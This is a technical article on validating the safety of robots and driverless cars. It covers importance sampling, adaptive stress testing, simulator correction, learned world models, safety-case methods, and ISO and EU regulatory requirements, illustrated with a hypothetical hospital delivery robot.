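Even a test that meets this requirement can give the wrong failure rate. Suppose the robot also falls in 1 of every 20,000 errands on dry floors, which raises its true failure rate to about 1.5 in 10,000. With 10,000 wet and 10,000 dry runs, there is a 61% chance that no dry fall occurs. The engineers would then report 1 in 10,000 with a small standard error. A single dry fall would nearly double their estimate, because it has 99 times the weight of a wet one.

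One precaution is to draw a fixed share of the test runs from ordinary conditions. If that share is 10%, no run's weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) bounds its weights this way. The method first searches for starting states from which the system tends to fail, then samples more of them to certify a limit on the overall failure probability.

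Weights are harder to control in long runs because a run's weight is the product of the weights of its random events. If each of 100 events is 10% more likely in use than in the test, the run's weight is about 14,000.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

The best-known demonstration of importance sampling on a complicated machine is a test of driverless cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) kept the importance weights from varying too widely by altering the surrounding traffic at only a few moments in each run. The simulated cars around the one under test mostly drove as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network set the probability that one of them would make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. To train that network, the researchers discarded the moments with no risk of a crash,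 which made up over 99% of the time steps.

In the basic test, the car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in ordinary simulated traffic and once in 310 runs in the altered traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. To measure the speed-up, Feng and colleagues counted how many runs each method needed to bring the 90% confidence margin of error down to 30% of the estimate.

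| Test | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs in altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

These counts leave out the computing needed to train the network. However, the researchers reused one trained network for a second driving system and still needed about a thousand times fewer runs.

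The 400-metre result is the most convincing because the team checked it with 234 million ordinary runs. Those runs contained only about 37 crashes, enough to confirm the overall rate but too few to show much about rare types of crash. On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual ones, and nobody could check the result against 25 million ordinary drives. With so few track runs, a rare kind of crash with a large weight, like the falls on dry floors, could easily be missing.

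The experiment varied the traffic and the shape of the road but not, for example, the weather. In the terms of He and colleagues' argument for probabilistic safety claims, importance sampling reduces the error from having too few samples, but it does not correct errors in the assumed distribution of scenarios or differences between the simulator and the real machine.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

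Adaptive stress testing looks for failures without estimating how often they happen. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treats the search as a problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Here the actions are disturbances to the robot's surroundings, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the goal as

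$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t}\ P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_t\in E$$

where the $a$ are disturbances, the $s$ are the resulting states and $E$ is the set of failures. A huge gust would knock over almost any drone, so finding that failure teaches the engineers little. Maximising the probability steers the search towards failures from ordinary disturbances. As *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) explains, the reward includes a penalty for runs that end without a failure, and can include a hint about which of those runs came closest.

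The search doesn't need access to the inner workings of the system under test. Lee used it on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) used it to find disturbances in camera images that make a neural network fail. Lee also describes a version that finds failures in one system that don't occur in another, which would help engineers check whether a software update introduced new faults.

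*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren and Corso, 2020) points out that finding the most likely failure puts an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. This limit applies to each path to failure, not to their total. If 100,000 paths each have a probability of 1 in a billion, the robot fails on average once in 10,000 runs. The limit also holds only if the search found the most likely failure, which reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee.

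For legged robots, a varied list of failures may be more useful than the single most likely one. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) builds a collection of simulated terrains that make a walking robot fail in different ways. Engineers can use such a collection to fix weaknesses, but not to estimate a failure rate, because that also depends on how often the robot meets such terrain.

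### Training on the failures

Engineers can also use risk predictions to choose what a robot practises. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to score how risky a situation is for the current policy. The candidate situations were 10,000 patches of terrain for a simulated four-legged Go2 robot and 1,331 different pushes for a simulated arm. The method sampled high-risk situations more often, used the results for further training, and weighted them to bring the training mix roughly back to normal frequencies.

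Failure rates fell by 59% to 67% in the walking and manipulation tests, and by 8% to 25% on two benchmarks for generalist policies. These figures measure how much the robots improved, whereas Feng and colleagues' speed-ups measure how much faster a crash rate could be estimated.

The risk scores aren't calibrated probabilities, but importance sampling doesn't need them to be. The weights depend on how often the engineers drew each situation, which they know exactly. Poor scores waste simulation runs, but they don't bias the estimate as long as every situation has some chance of being drawn.

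Training on rare failures can make a robot worse at ordinary work. In a small classification exercise, He and colleagues compared two training sets of equal size, one with more kinds of exception and the other with more variety among ordinary cases. Training on the first set gave higher accuracy on exceptions missing from the second (77% versus 45%), but lower accuracy on ordinary cases (71% versus 92%). Their finished systems therefore keep the original policy and can switch to the one trained on rare failures when the risk score is high.

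Engineers at ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of legged robots, report that learned walking controllers can still fail in rare cases even when they perform well on average. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) use predicted safety costs to choose which terrains and past disturbances a robot practises on. They have applied the method to two production walking systems.

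### Inferring friction and stiffness

All these methods can measure a simulated robot's failures precisely while the simulator is wrong about the real one. Probabilistic inference can reduce this problem by estimating the simulator's unknown settings, such as friction or mass, from real observations. A simulator can generate movements for any settings, but usually no formula gives the probability of a particular movement. Likelihood-free inference avoids the need for one:

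1. Draw many settings $\theta$ from a stated range and simulate the result $x$ of each.
2. Train a neural network $q_\phi(\theta\mid x)$ to estimate which settings could have produced a given result.
3. Give the network a real observation $x^r$ to get a belief about the real settings.
4. Draw new settings from that belief and repeat.

The belief is

$$\hat p(\theta\mid x^r)\ \propto\ \frac{p(\theta)}{\tilde p(\theta)}\;q_\phi(\theta\mid x^r)$$

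where $p$ is the prior and $\tilde p$ is the distribution that supplied the simulated settings. The ratio corrects for the difference between them, as the weight does in importance sampling.

Engineers can then test the robot across the whole belief. Suppose a floor has an 80% chance of being rough, where the robot falls once in 10,000 runs, and a 20% chance of being smooth, where it falls once in 100. Testing only on rough floors would give a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, while averaging over the belief gives about 1 in 480. The average fairly summarizes what the engineers know, but in any one building the robot will fall at one rate or the other, so a buyer should see both rates.

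### When the true value lies outside the range

Bayes' rule gives zero probability to any value outside the range the engineers assumed. Suppose they assume that a floor's friction coefficient lies between 0.4 and 0.8, but the floor is wet and the true value is 0.2. A measurement gives 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If all values in the assumed range start out equally probable, the updated estimate is 0.41, close to the lower limit, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so it appears five times more precise than the measurement.

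At 1 m/s, a sliding robot would stop within about 12 cm if the friction coefficient were 0.41, but on the real floor it needs 25 cm. A million simulated runs with friction values drawn from the robot's belief wouldn't reveal the difference, because none of them would include a floor that slippery.

Kamaras, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2025) encountered this problem in *Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real*, where a robot arm swings a silicone strip to knock the top cube off a stack. They inferred each strip's length and stiffness from video. For two of the four strips, the inferred distribution was concentrated at the edge of the assumed range. In a separate test with a simulated population of predators and prey, leaving the true values of two parameters out of the range also made the estimates of the other two inaccurate.

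Their remedy, EDGE, treats the pile-up as a sign that the range may be too narrow. If more than a small amount of probability, such as 0.5%, lies near one end of the range, EDGE extends that end by a fifth of the range's width and repeats the inference. Starting with a very wide range would avoid the problem but waste computing, because many extreme settings make the simulation fail.

One of the strips was 290 mm long, well inside the assumed range of 195 to 305 mm, but the inference put its length above the upper limit. Kamaras and colleagues note that the settings that best reproduce an object's behaviour can differ from its true properties. A longer simulated strip may have compensated for some other error in the simulation. Settings chosen this way can match the recorded movement and still predict a different one badly.

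The team used the beliefs to train controllers in simulation, then tested ten controllers on the four real strips, with four runs per combination. Extending the range improved performance on three strips. On the fourth, which the original range already covered well, the controller trained with EDGE did worse. So few runs are weak evidence of how much the controllers improved, but the pile-up was clear, and any engineer who uses such a method can check for it.

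### Correcting the simulator with paired runs

Engineers can also accept that the simulator is wrong and measure by how much. They run the real robot in a few situations, simulate the same situations, and use the average difference to correct a much larger set of simulated runs. In SureSim, the method that Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present, the estimate of the robot's average score is

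$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i$$

$Y_i$ is the real score in situation $i$ and $f_i$ is the simulated one. There are $n$ paired situations and $N$ that the engineers only simulate. If the robot averages 80% in simulation, but scores an average of 10 points lower in reality across the paired runs, the estimate is 70%.

This helps only if the differences $Y-f$ vary less than the real scores do. A simulator that always scores 10 points too high is nearly as useful as a perfect one, because the correction removes a constant error. But a simulator is useless if its individual results are unrelated to the real ones, even if its average is right.

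Badithela and colleagues tested the method on an arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, with partial credit for attempts such as a successful grasp followed by a bad release. A single simulated run was a poor guide to a single real one, so they averaged 20 simulated runs that started within a 2 cm square around the real starting point. Each test used 60 paired evaluations:

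| Policy and starting positions | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | over 25% |
| $\pi_0$, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| $\pi_0$, three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

The saving is the number of extra real evaluations needed to get an equally narrow 90% confidence interval without simulation. For the diffusion policy, adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. Reaching that width with real objects alone would take about 80 of them instead of 60. Each object needed five real runs, so the method saved about 100 of 400 runs. For $\pi_0$, each evaluation was a single run, so a 20% saving amounts to about 15 of 75 runs.

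These savings are much smaller than the thousandfold speed-ups in the traffic experiment because SureSim estimates the real robot's performance, which limits how much simulation can help. In the four-position test, the benefit levelled off after about 500 simulated evaluations. The remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs, and only more hardware runs could reduce it.

The interval's guarantee assumes that the simulated objects come from the same distribution as the real ones. The extra objects came from online collections, and all the team could do was filter out those that looked unlike anything in the real set. The team also compared SureSim with an older method that relies on an estimated variance. As the number of simulated runs grew, the older method's intervals became less likely to contain the true average, so a narrower interval isn't always better.

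A small number of paired runs can't verify a very low failure rate. If a loose cable that the simulator leaves out makes the real robot fail once in 1,000 runs, there is a 94% chance that 60 paired runs will include no such failure. The correction for it would then be zero. A valid confidence interval has to allow for the chance of missing such failures, so its upper limit can't fall much below the roughly 5% that 60 hardware runs without a failure would support on their own.

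### Learned world models as test environments

Building a physics simulation of every kitchen takes a lot of work. With a learned world model, engineers can start a test from a photograph instead. The model is a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after each action. In *ProWorld* (2026), the network also predicts the positions of the robot's joints. The policy under test receives the predicted images and positions and chooses its next action, and the process repeats until the run ends.

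*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) uses a simpler test. Its video model generates a video from the first image and the whole sequence of actions in a session, and a language model judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. This tests whether the video model can predict the results of given actions, but not whether a policy would choose the same actions if it saw generated images.

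*DreamTrue* (2026) deals with a common error in which generated videos show a robot holding an object that it failed to grasp. *WorldLine* (2026) measures how often a model correctly predicts the outcome of a single run.

| World model | Compared with | Extent of the test | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProWorld* | Real robots | 3 policies on 4 tasks | Correlation of 0.95 between success rates |
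| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Real robots | 6 policies, 90 sessions each | Correlation of 0.98 between success rates |
| *DreamTrue* | Physics simulator | 4 policies, 240 runs in total | Average error of 7.1 percentage points, down from 12.9 |
| *WorldLine* | Recorded outcomes | Single runs from two datasets | 74% of outcomes correct |

The high correlations are good evidence that world models can rank policies whose success rates differ widely, but poor evidence about safety, because correlation does not detect some kinds of error. Suppose three policies succeed in 50%, 70% and 90% of real runs, and a world model predicts 75%, 85% and 95%. The correlation is 1, even though each predicted failure rate is half the real one.

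World models can overestimate how well a policy performs on a real robot. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in the world model than on the real robot when they started from the same 20 positions per task. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found the same tendency in both models it tested, though with only five real runs for each policy and task. One likely cause is that world models are trained on robot datasets that contain many more successes than failures. *ProWorld* therefore includes failed actions in its training.

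Predictions of single runs are much less reliable than the rankings, because individual errors partly cancel when engineers average over many runs. A search for rare failures relies on the single-run predictions, so it loses this benefit. If a robot fails in 1 of 1,000 runs, and the model misclassifies 26% of both successes and failures, it will label about 260 runs as failures, of which at most one is real.

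The agreement may also not carry over to new policies. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches unfamiliar states or exploits an error in the model. A policy trained inside the model is especially likely to do this. If cups in the generated video never slip, the policy can learn a loose, fast grip that scores well in the model but drops real cups. A stress test inside the same model wouldn't find the fault, so engineers would need paired runs of the new policy on a real robot.

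## Safety cases, standards and what certifiers accept

A safety case joins separate pieces of evidence into an argument. Without one, a hospital manager deciding whether to allow a delivery robot in the corridors would get little help from a calibration score, a theorem and 3,000 trial runs, because each covers only one part of the robot or one kind of failure. Engineers start with a top claim and break it into smaller claims until a test or calculation can support each one directly. They often draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, evidence and assumptions.

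### A hospital delivery robot

A hypothetical robot carries linen and medicines along corridors at up to 1 m/s. A neural network finds people in its camera images. A Bayesian tracker combines these detections into a probabilistic estimate of where each person is and where they are heading, which the robot uses to slow down or steer around them. If anything enters a zone around the robot, a separate laser scanner near the floor applies the brakes through its own circuit, without any learned software.

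The top claim is that the robot's collisions injure people less than once per 100,000 hours of operation in this hospital's dry, level corridors.

| Hazard | Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera misses a person | The detector finds people within 5 m in at least 98% of frames | Labelled images from the hospital | The images cover everyone the robot will meet, including patients on trolleys |
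| The tracker loses a person | The robot fails to avoid fewer than 1 in 1,000 people | Trials with volunteers and mannequins | People stay hidden behind beds and doors no longer than in the trials |
| The robot doesn't brake | The stop function fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases where the tracker has failed | Component failure rates and daily self-tests | Nothing hides a person from both the camera and the scanner |
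| The floor is wet | The robot recognises wet floors and stays off them | Trials at the edges of wet areas | Wet floors look different from dry ones to its sensors |
| The robot blocks an emergency team | One person can push it aside within five seconds | Timed drills with staff | Somebody is free to push it |

The last hazard isn't a collision, so the hospital needs a separate top claim for it.

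Suppose the robot meets 20 people an hour whom it would hit if it did nothing. The collision rate is then at most

$$20\times10^{-3}\times10^{-4}=2\times10^{-6}\ \text{per hour}$$

or one in 500,000 hours. That is five times better than the top claim, even if every collision causes an injury.

The weakest point is the assumption that the camera and the scanner fail independently. A patient's arm hanging from a trolley may look unfamiliar to the detector and also pass above the scanner's beam. If one in 100 of the tracker's failures has a shared cause like this, the robot will hit someone about once in 5,000 hours, 20 times the claimed rate. The top claim would then be false even if the component failure rates and the trial results were all accurate.

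Engineers can test this assumption by collecting scenes in which the tracker fails and running the stop function in them. To meet the top claim, the stop function may fail in at most 1 in 2,000 of these scenes. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 tests without a failure. Tests with a cardboard tube in an empty corridor wouldn't help, because the tracker doesn't fail there.

Combining subclaims also weakens confidence. If each of the four subclaims about collisions has 95% confidence, the chance that the tests wrongly support at least one of them could be as high as 20%. To keep that chance to 5%, the engineers would need 98.75% confidence in each, which raises the number of clean runs needed for a 1-in-1,000 claim from 2,995 to 4,380. A theorem or a Markov model could replace some of those runs, but the engineers would have to list its assumptions in the last column of the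 table.

### York's methods for building the argument

The University of York publishes two widely cited methods for this work. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe AMLAS, which covers a single learned component such as the person detector. It has six stages:

1. Establish what the component does, where it will work, and which of the machine's safety requirements depend on it.
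2. Turn those requirements into measurable ones for a neural network.
3. Specify and check the data for training and testing.
4. Train the network and justify the choices made.
5. Test it on data that its developers haven't used.
6. Install it in the machine, test it again there, and monitor it in use.

Each stage comes with a partly written argument that engineers complete for their own system. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian detector, the whole process produces 34 pieces of documented evidence.

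Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car that must obey stop signs. Its detector has to find any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. These figures can only be judged alongside the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate allows a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the car must wait for several detections before it brakes.

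In the second stage, the three requirements become one score, mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. The example sets a minimum of 0.90. A network could offset badly placed boxes with few false detections, so the engineers also have to show that any network reaching 0.90 meets all three original requirements. The network must reach this score in different levels of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and for signs that are damaged or partly hidden. The listed levels make 1,728 combinations, far more than most teams could photograph, so engineers have to choose the most difficult ones or create them artificially.

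The monitoring in the sixth stage can reveal hazards that nobody foresaw. In one application, a system for diagnosing prostate cancer correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. The team had to revisit its hazard analysis, which hadn't included that failure. The hospital robot's makers should likewise expect to add rows to their table after the first months of use.

Other teams have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment and wildfire alerts, and NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adapts it for health care. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to software that learns by trial and error, using a delivery vehicle as its example, but leaves demonstration on a physical robot to future work. These applications show that teams can carry out the process, but they don't measure whether the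 resulting systems cause fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise safety metrics as an open question.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* covers the whole machine. Its latest version (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) has eight stages. Engineers define the operating domain, find the hazardous scenarios, and decide how the machine should behave to stay safe. They then derive safety requirements, check the design against them, and look for hazards that the design introduces. The last two stages deal with operation outside the domain and with testing.

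SACE requires a separate safety claim for what happens outside the operating domain, which many safety arguments don't cover. Engineers have to show that the machine detects when it is approaching or crossing the boundary in either direction, neither too early nor too late, and without switching rapidly back and forth. They also need a plan that minimises risk if the machine ends up outside. For the hospital robot, this means treating a floor as wet slightly before the puddle starts, and having a safe way to leave if someone spills water around it.

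Handing control to a person is one such plan, but it is slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers who took over an automated car needed around 35 seconds to steer it steadily. McDermid, in *Assurance of Remote Inspection Robots*, reports Volvo data on emergency braking in which a third of drivers took control promptly, a third took it late, and a third did nothing because they didn't want to interfere. A safety case for the hospital robot therefore can't rely on a nurse to prevent a collision.

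Neither method determines how safe a robot must be. SACE assumes that an acceptable definition of "safe enough" already exists, so the figure of one injury per 100,000 hours would have to come from elsewhere. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the engineers who judge a risk acceptable are often not the people exposed to it, who in a hospital would mostly be patients and staff.

### What regulators and researchers want to see

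In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including the national regulators for workplace safety, nuclear sites and aviation, met roboticists in Manchester to discuss autonomous inspection robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants expected a mixture of simulation, physical tests and real-world trials. A safety case should cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and show that operators can intervene. Tests should also show that the AI and the safety system are independent of each other. The hospital case depends on this independence.

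The group that discussed nuclear robots added that hardware should compensate for software errors. The rail group wanted high-integrity sensors such as laser scanners to avoid collisions. The workshop report keeps the regulators' answers anonymous, so it doesn't show how many of the six bodies supported each demand. It also gives no acceptable failure rate or number of trials, so a manufacturer would learn which kinds of evidence to collect but not how much. McDermid lists "how much evidence is enough" among the issues that still need work.

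*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) collects several published objections to safety cases, including that they encourage confirmation bias and handle uncertainty poorly. A company that wants to sell its robot has a strong incentive to look for evidence that supports its claims and little incentive to look for counterexamples such as arms hanging from trolleys. Paying outsiders to challenge the assumptions in the last column would help. Aviation bodies differed on the approach, at least a few years ago. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes a NASA report describing assurance cases as the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous systems, but found no explicit mention of them in the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning.

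*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer addressed standards, which Sárosi found were lagging behind the technology.

### Standards and EU law in October 2026

Robot standards express the reliability of a safety function as a performance level from a to e, a scale taken from the general machinery standard ISO 13849-1. Level d, a common requirement for robots, means an average of between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per 10 million hours. Engineers work out the level from component failure rates, the amount of duplication, the share of faults that self-tests detect, and protection against common-cause failures.

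Suppose the hospital robot's stop function is at the worst end of level d and tests itself once a day. A fault would go unnoticed for 12 hours on average, so the chance that the function is broken when the robot has to stop is about 1 in 83,000. This easily meets the 1-in-10,000 subclaim, but only for faults in the scanner, wiring and brakes. The figure doesn't cover the arm above the beam or a neural network's failure to recognise a person, because both can happen when all the hardware is working perfectly.

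| Document | Applies to | Limit on dangerous failures | Outside assessment | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Performance levels for safety functions | Not required by the standard | 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, but not medical devices | Performance levels for safety functions | Not required by the standard | 2014 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Not yet final | Not yet final | Expected by mid-2028 |
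| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in or near safety functions | None; guidance only | None | 2024 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU | None in the law itself | Required for some learned safety components | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act requirements for machinery | High-risk AI in machinery | Manufacturer sets thresholds | Through the Machinery Regulation | Due by 2 August 2028 |

The hospital robot fits these standards awkwardly. ISO 10218 excludes places open to the public. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers robots that assist or carry people, and its closest category is the mobile servant robot. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the guidance on AI in functional safety, groups AI by how it is used and by whether existing safety methods can deal with it. None of the documents appears to give a rule for Bayesian evidence, such as how confident a prior may be or how an assessor should judge a tracker's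 probability estimates. A manufacturer that wants such evidence accepted has to persuade the assessor case by case.

The EU Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment for six categories of product, according to the European Parliament's summary. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Baker McKenzie's *Machinery Regulation* (2024) lists a further category for machinery with embedded systems. The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. The term may cover only systems that keep learning after they are sold, or it may also cover networks that stay fixed after training, as most do.

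On the broader reading, the hospital robot's detector would need third-party assessment if the safety function relied on it. If the scanner were the only safety function, the detector would probably fall outside this category. The law therefore gives manufacturers a commercial reason to keep learned components out of safety functions, whether or not that makes the robot safer.

The EU's machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency. Until then, manufacturers follow the 2006 machinery directive. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* confirms that the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, didn't change this date.

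Under the Omnibus, the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery, so in principle a manufacturer needs one conformity assessment instead of two (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*). The European Commission has to write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. They must cover risk management, data, documentation, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, according to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026). Until AI-specific machinery standards exist, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to demonstrate compliance. The Act also requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems against probability thresholds defined beforehand, but it doesn't specify the thresholds.

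Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the delay a "two-year limbo" and argues that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. The delay does leave a gap, but the Machinery Regulation will apply for the last 18 months of it, including the compulsory assessment of some learned safety components.

A robot that counts as a medical device follows a different route. techUK's *EU AI Omnibus deal reached* explains that medical devices stay under the AI Act's direct rules, and Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into them. A robot that only carries linen probably isn't a medical device, but one that decides which medicine to hand to a patient might be.

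### Learned components in the safety function

Engineers disagree about whether a neural network should ever be part of what keeps people safe. In *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026), Bearman argues that learned software may steer the robot, but a simple, separate, certified system must be able to stop it. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on hazardous environments, is less strict and would let a learned classifier influence the robot's movements, but only after a more analysable "governor" has checked its output.

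The argument for a simple stop is that engineers can test and calculate nearly everything about it. They know how scanners and brakes fail, and updating the detector's software doesn't change that. The drawback is the space it needs. If the hospital robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 1.2 seconds to stop from 1 m/s. It travels 0.7 metres in that time, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.9, so the scanner's zone has to reach 2.6 metres ahead. If the robot moves at 0.3 m/s, 0.9 metres is enough.

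The scanner's circuit can measure the wheel speed and choose the zone accordingly. The learned detector is then useful outside the safety function, where it slows the robot early so that the zone shrinks before anyone enters it. If the detector misses someone, the robot is still moving fast and the zone is still long, so the scanner stops the robot abruptly but safely, provided the scanner can detect the person.

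This stops working well in a crowd. People in a busy corridor pass within 0.9 metres all the time, and the robot would stop for each of them. To keep moving, it would have to distinguish somebody walking past from somebody about to step in front of it, which a scanner zone can't do. This is the argument for using learned perception in the safety function. Mint reports that Nvidia has announced a system for humanoids that interprets sensor data about hazards and stops the robot only when conditions are unsafe. An Nvidia director said that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. Frequent communication makes it harder to show that the two fail independently, as the regulators in Manchester wanted.

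Balancing robots, such as Ding and colleagues' humanoid, pose a different problem because they need a working controller to stand still. Their stop function therefore includes some complicated software, whether or not it uses a neural network. Neura Robotics says its 176-pound humanoid first tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Dexmate instead puts its robot on a heavy wheeled base. A hospital delivery robot has no stairs to climb, so wheels remove the problem with little drawback.

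Supporters of learned perception accept that a single network isn't reliable enough. In the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), Simon Burton of the car-parts maker Bosch describes a network that might give an 83% probability of a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, almost identical one. He proposes running radar and cameras in parallel, with both learned and conventional software, and checking that pedestrians don't vanish between frames. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* shows that engineers can write a full safety case for a learned detector that triggers emergency braking for pedestrians. But that system backs up a human driver, and the hospital robot doesn't have one.

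For a slow, wheeled robot, the separate stop is the better choice on present evidence. Its failure rates are known, and its main drawbacks are delays and the occasional blocked corridor. In a dense crowd, or for a robot that can't always stop safely, learned perception may be unavoidable, but then it needs equally strong evidence. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a learned safety function causes less than one dangerous failure per million hours would require a hundred robots to run day and night for nearly three and a half years without a dangerous failure.
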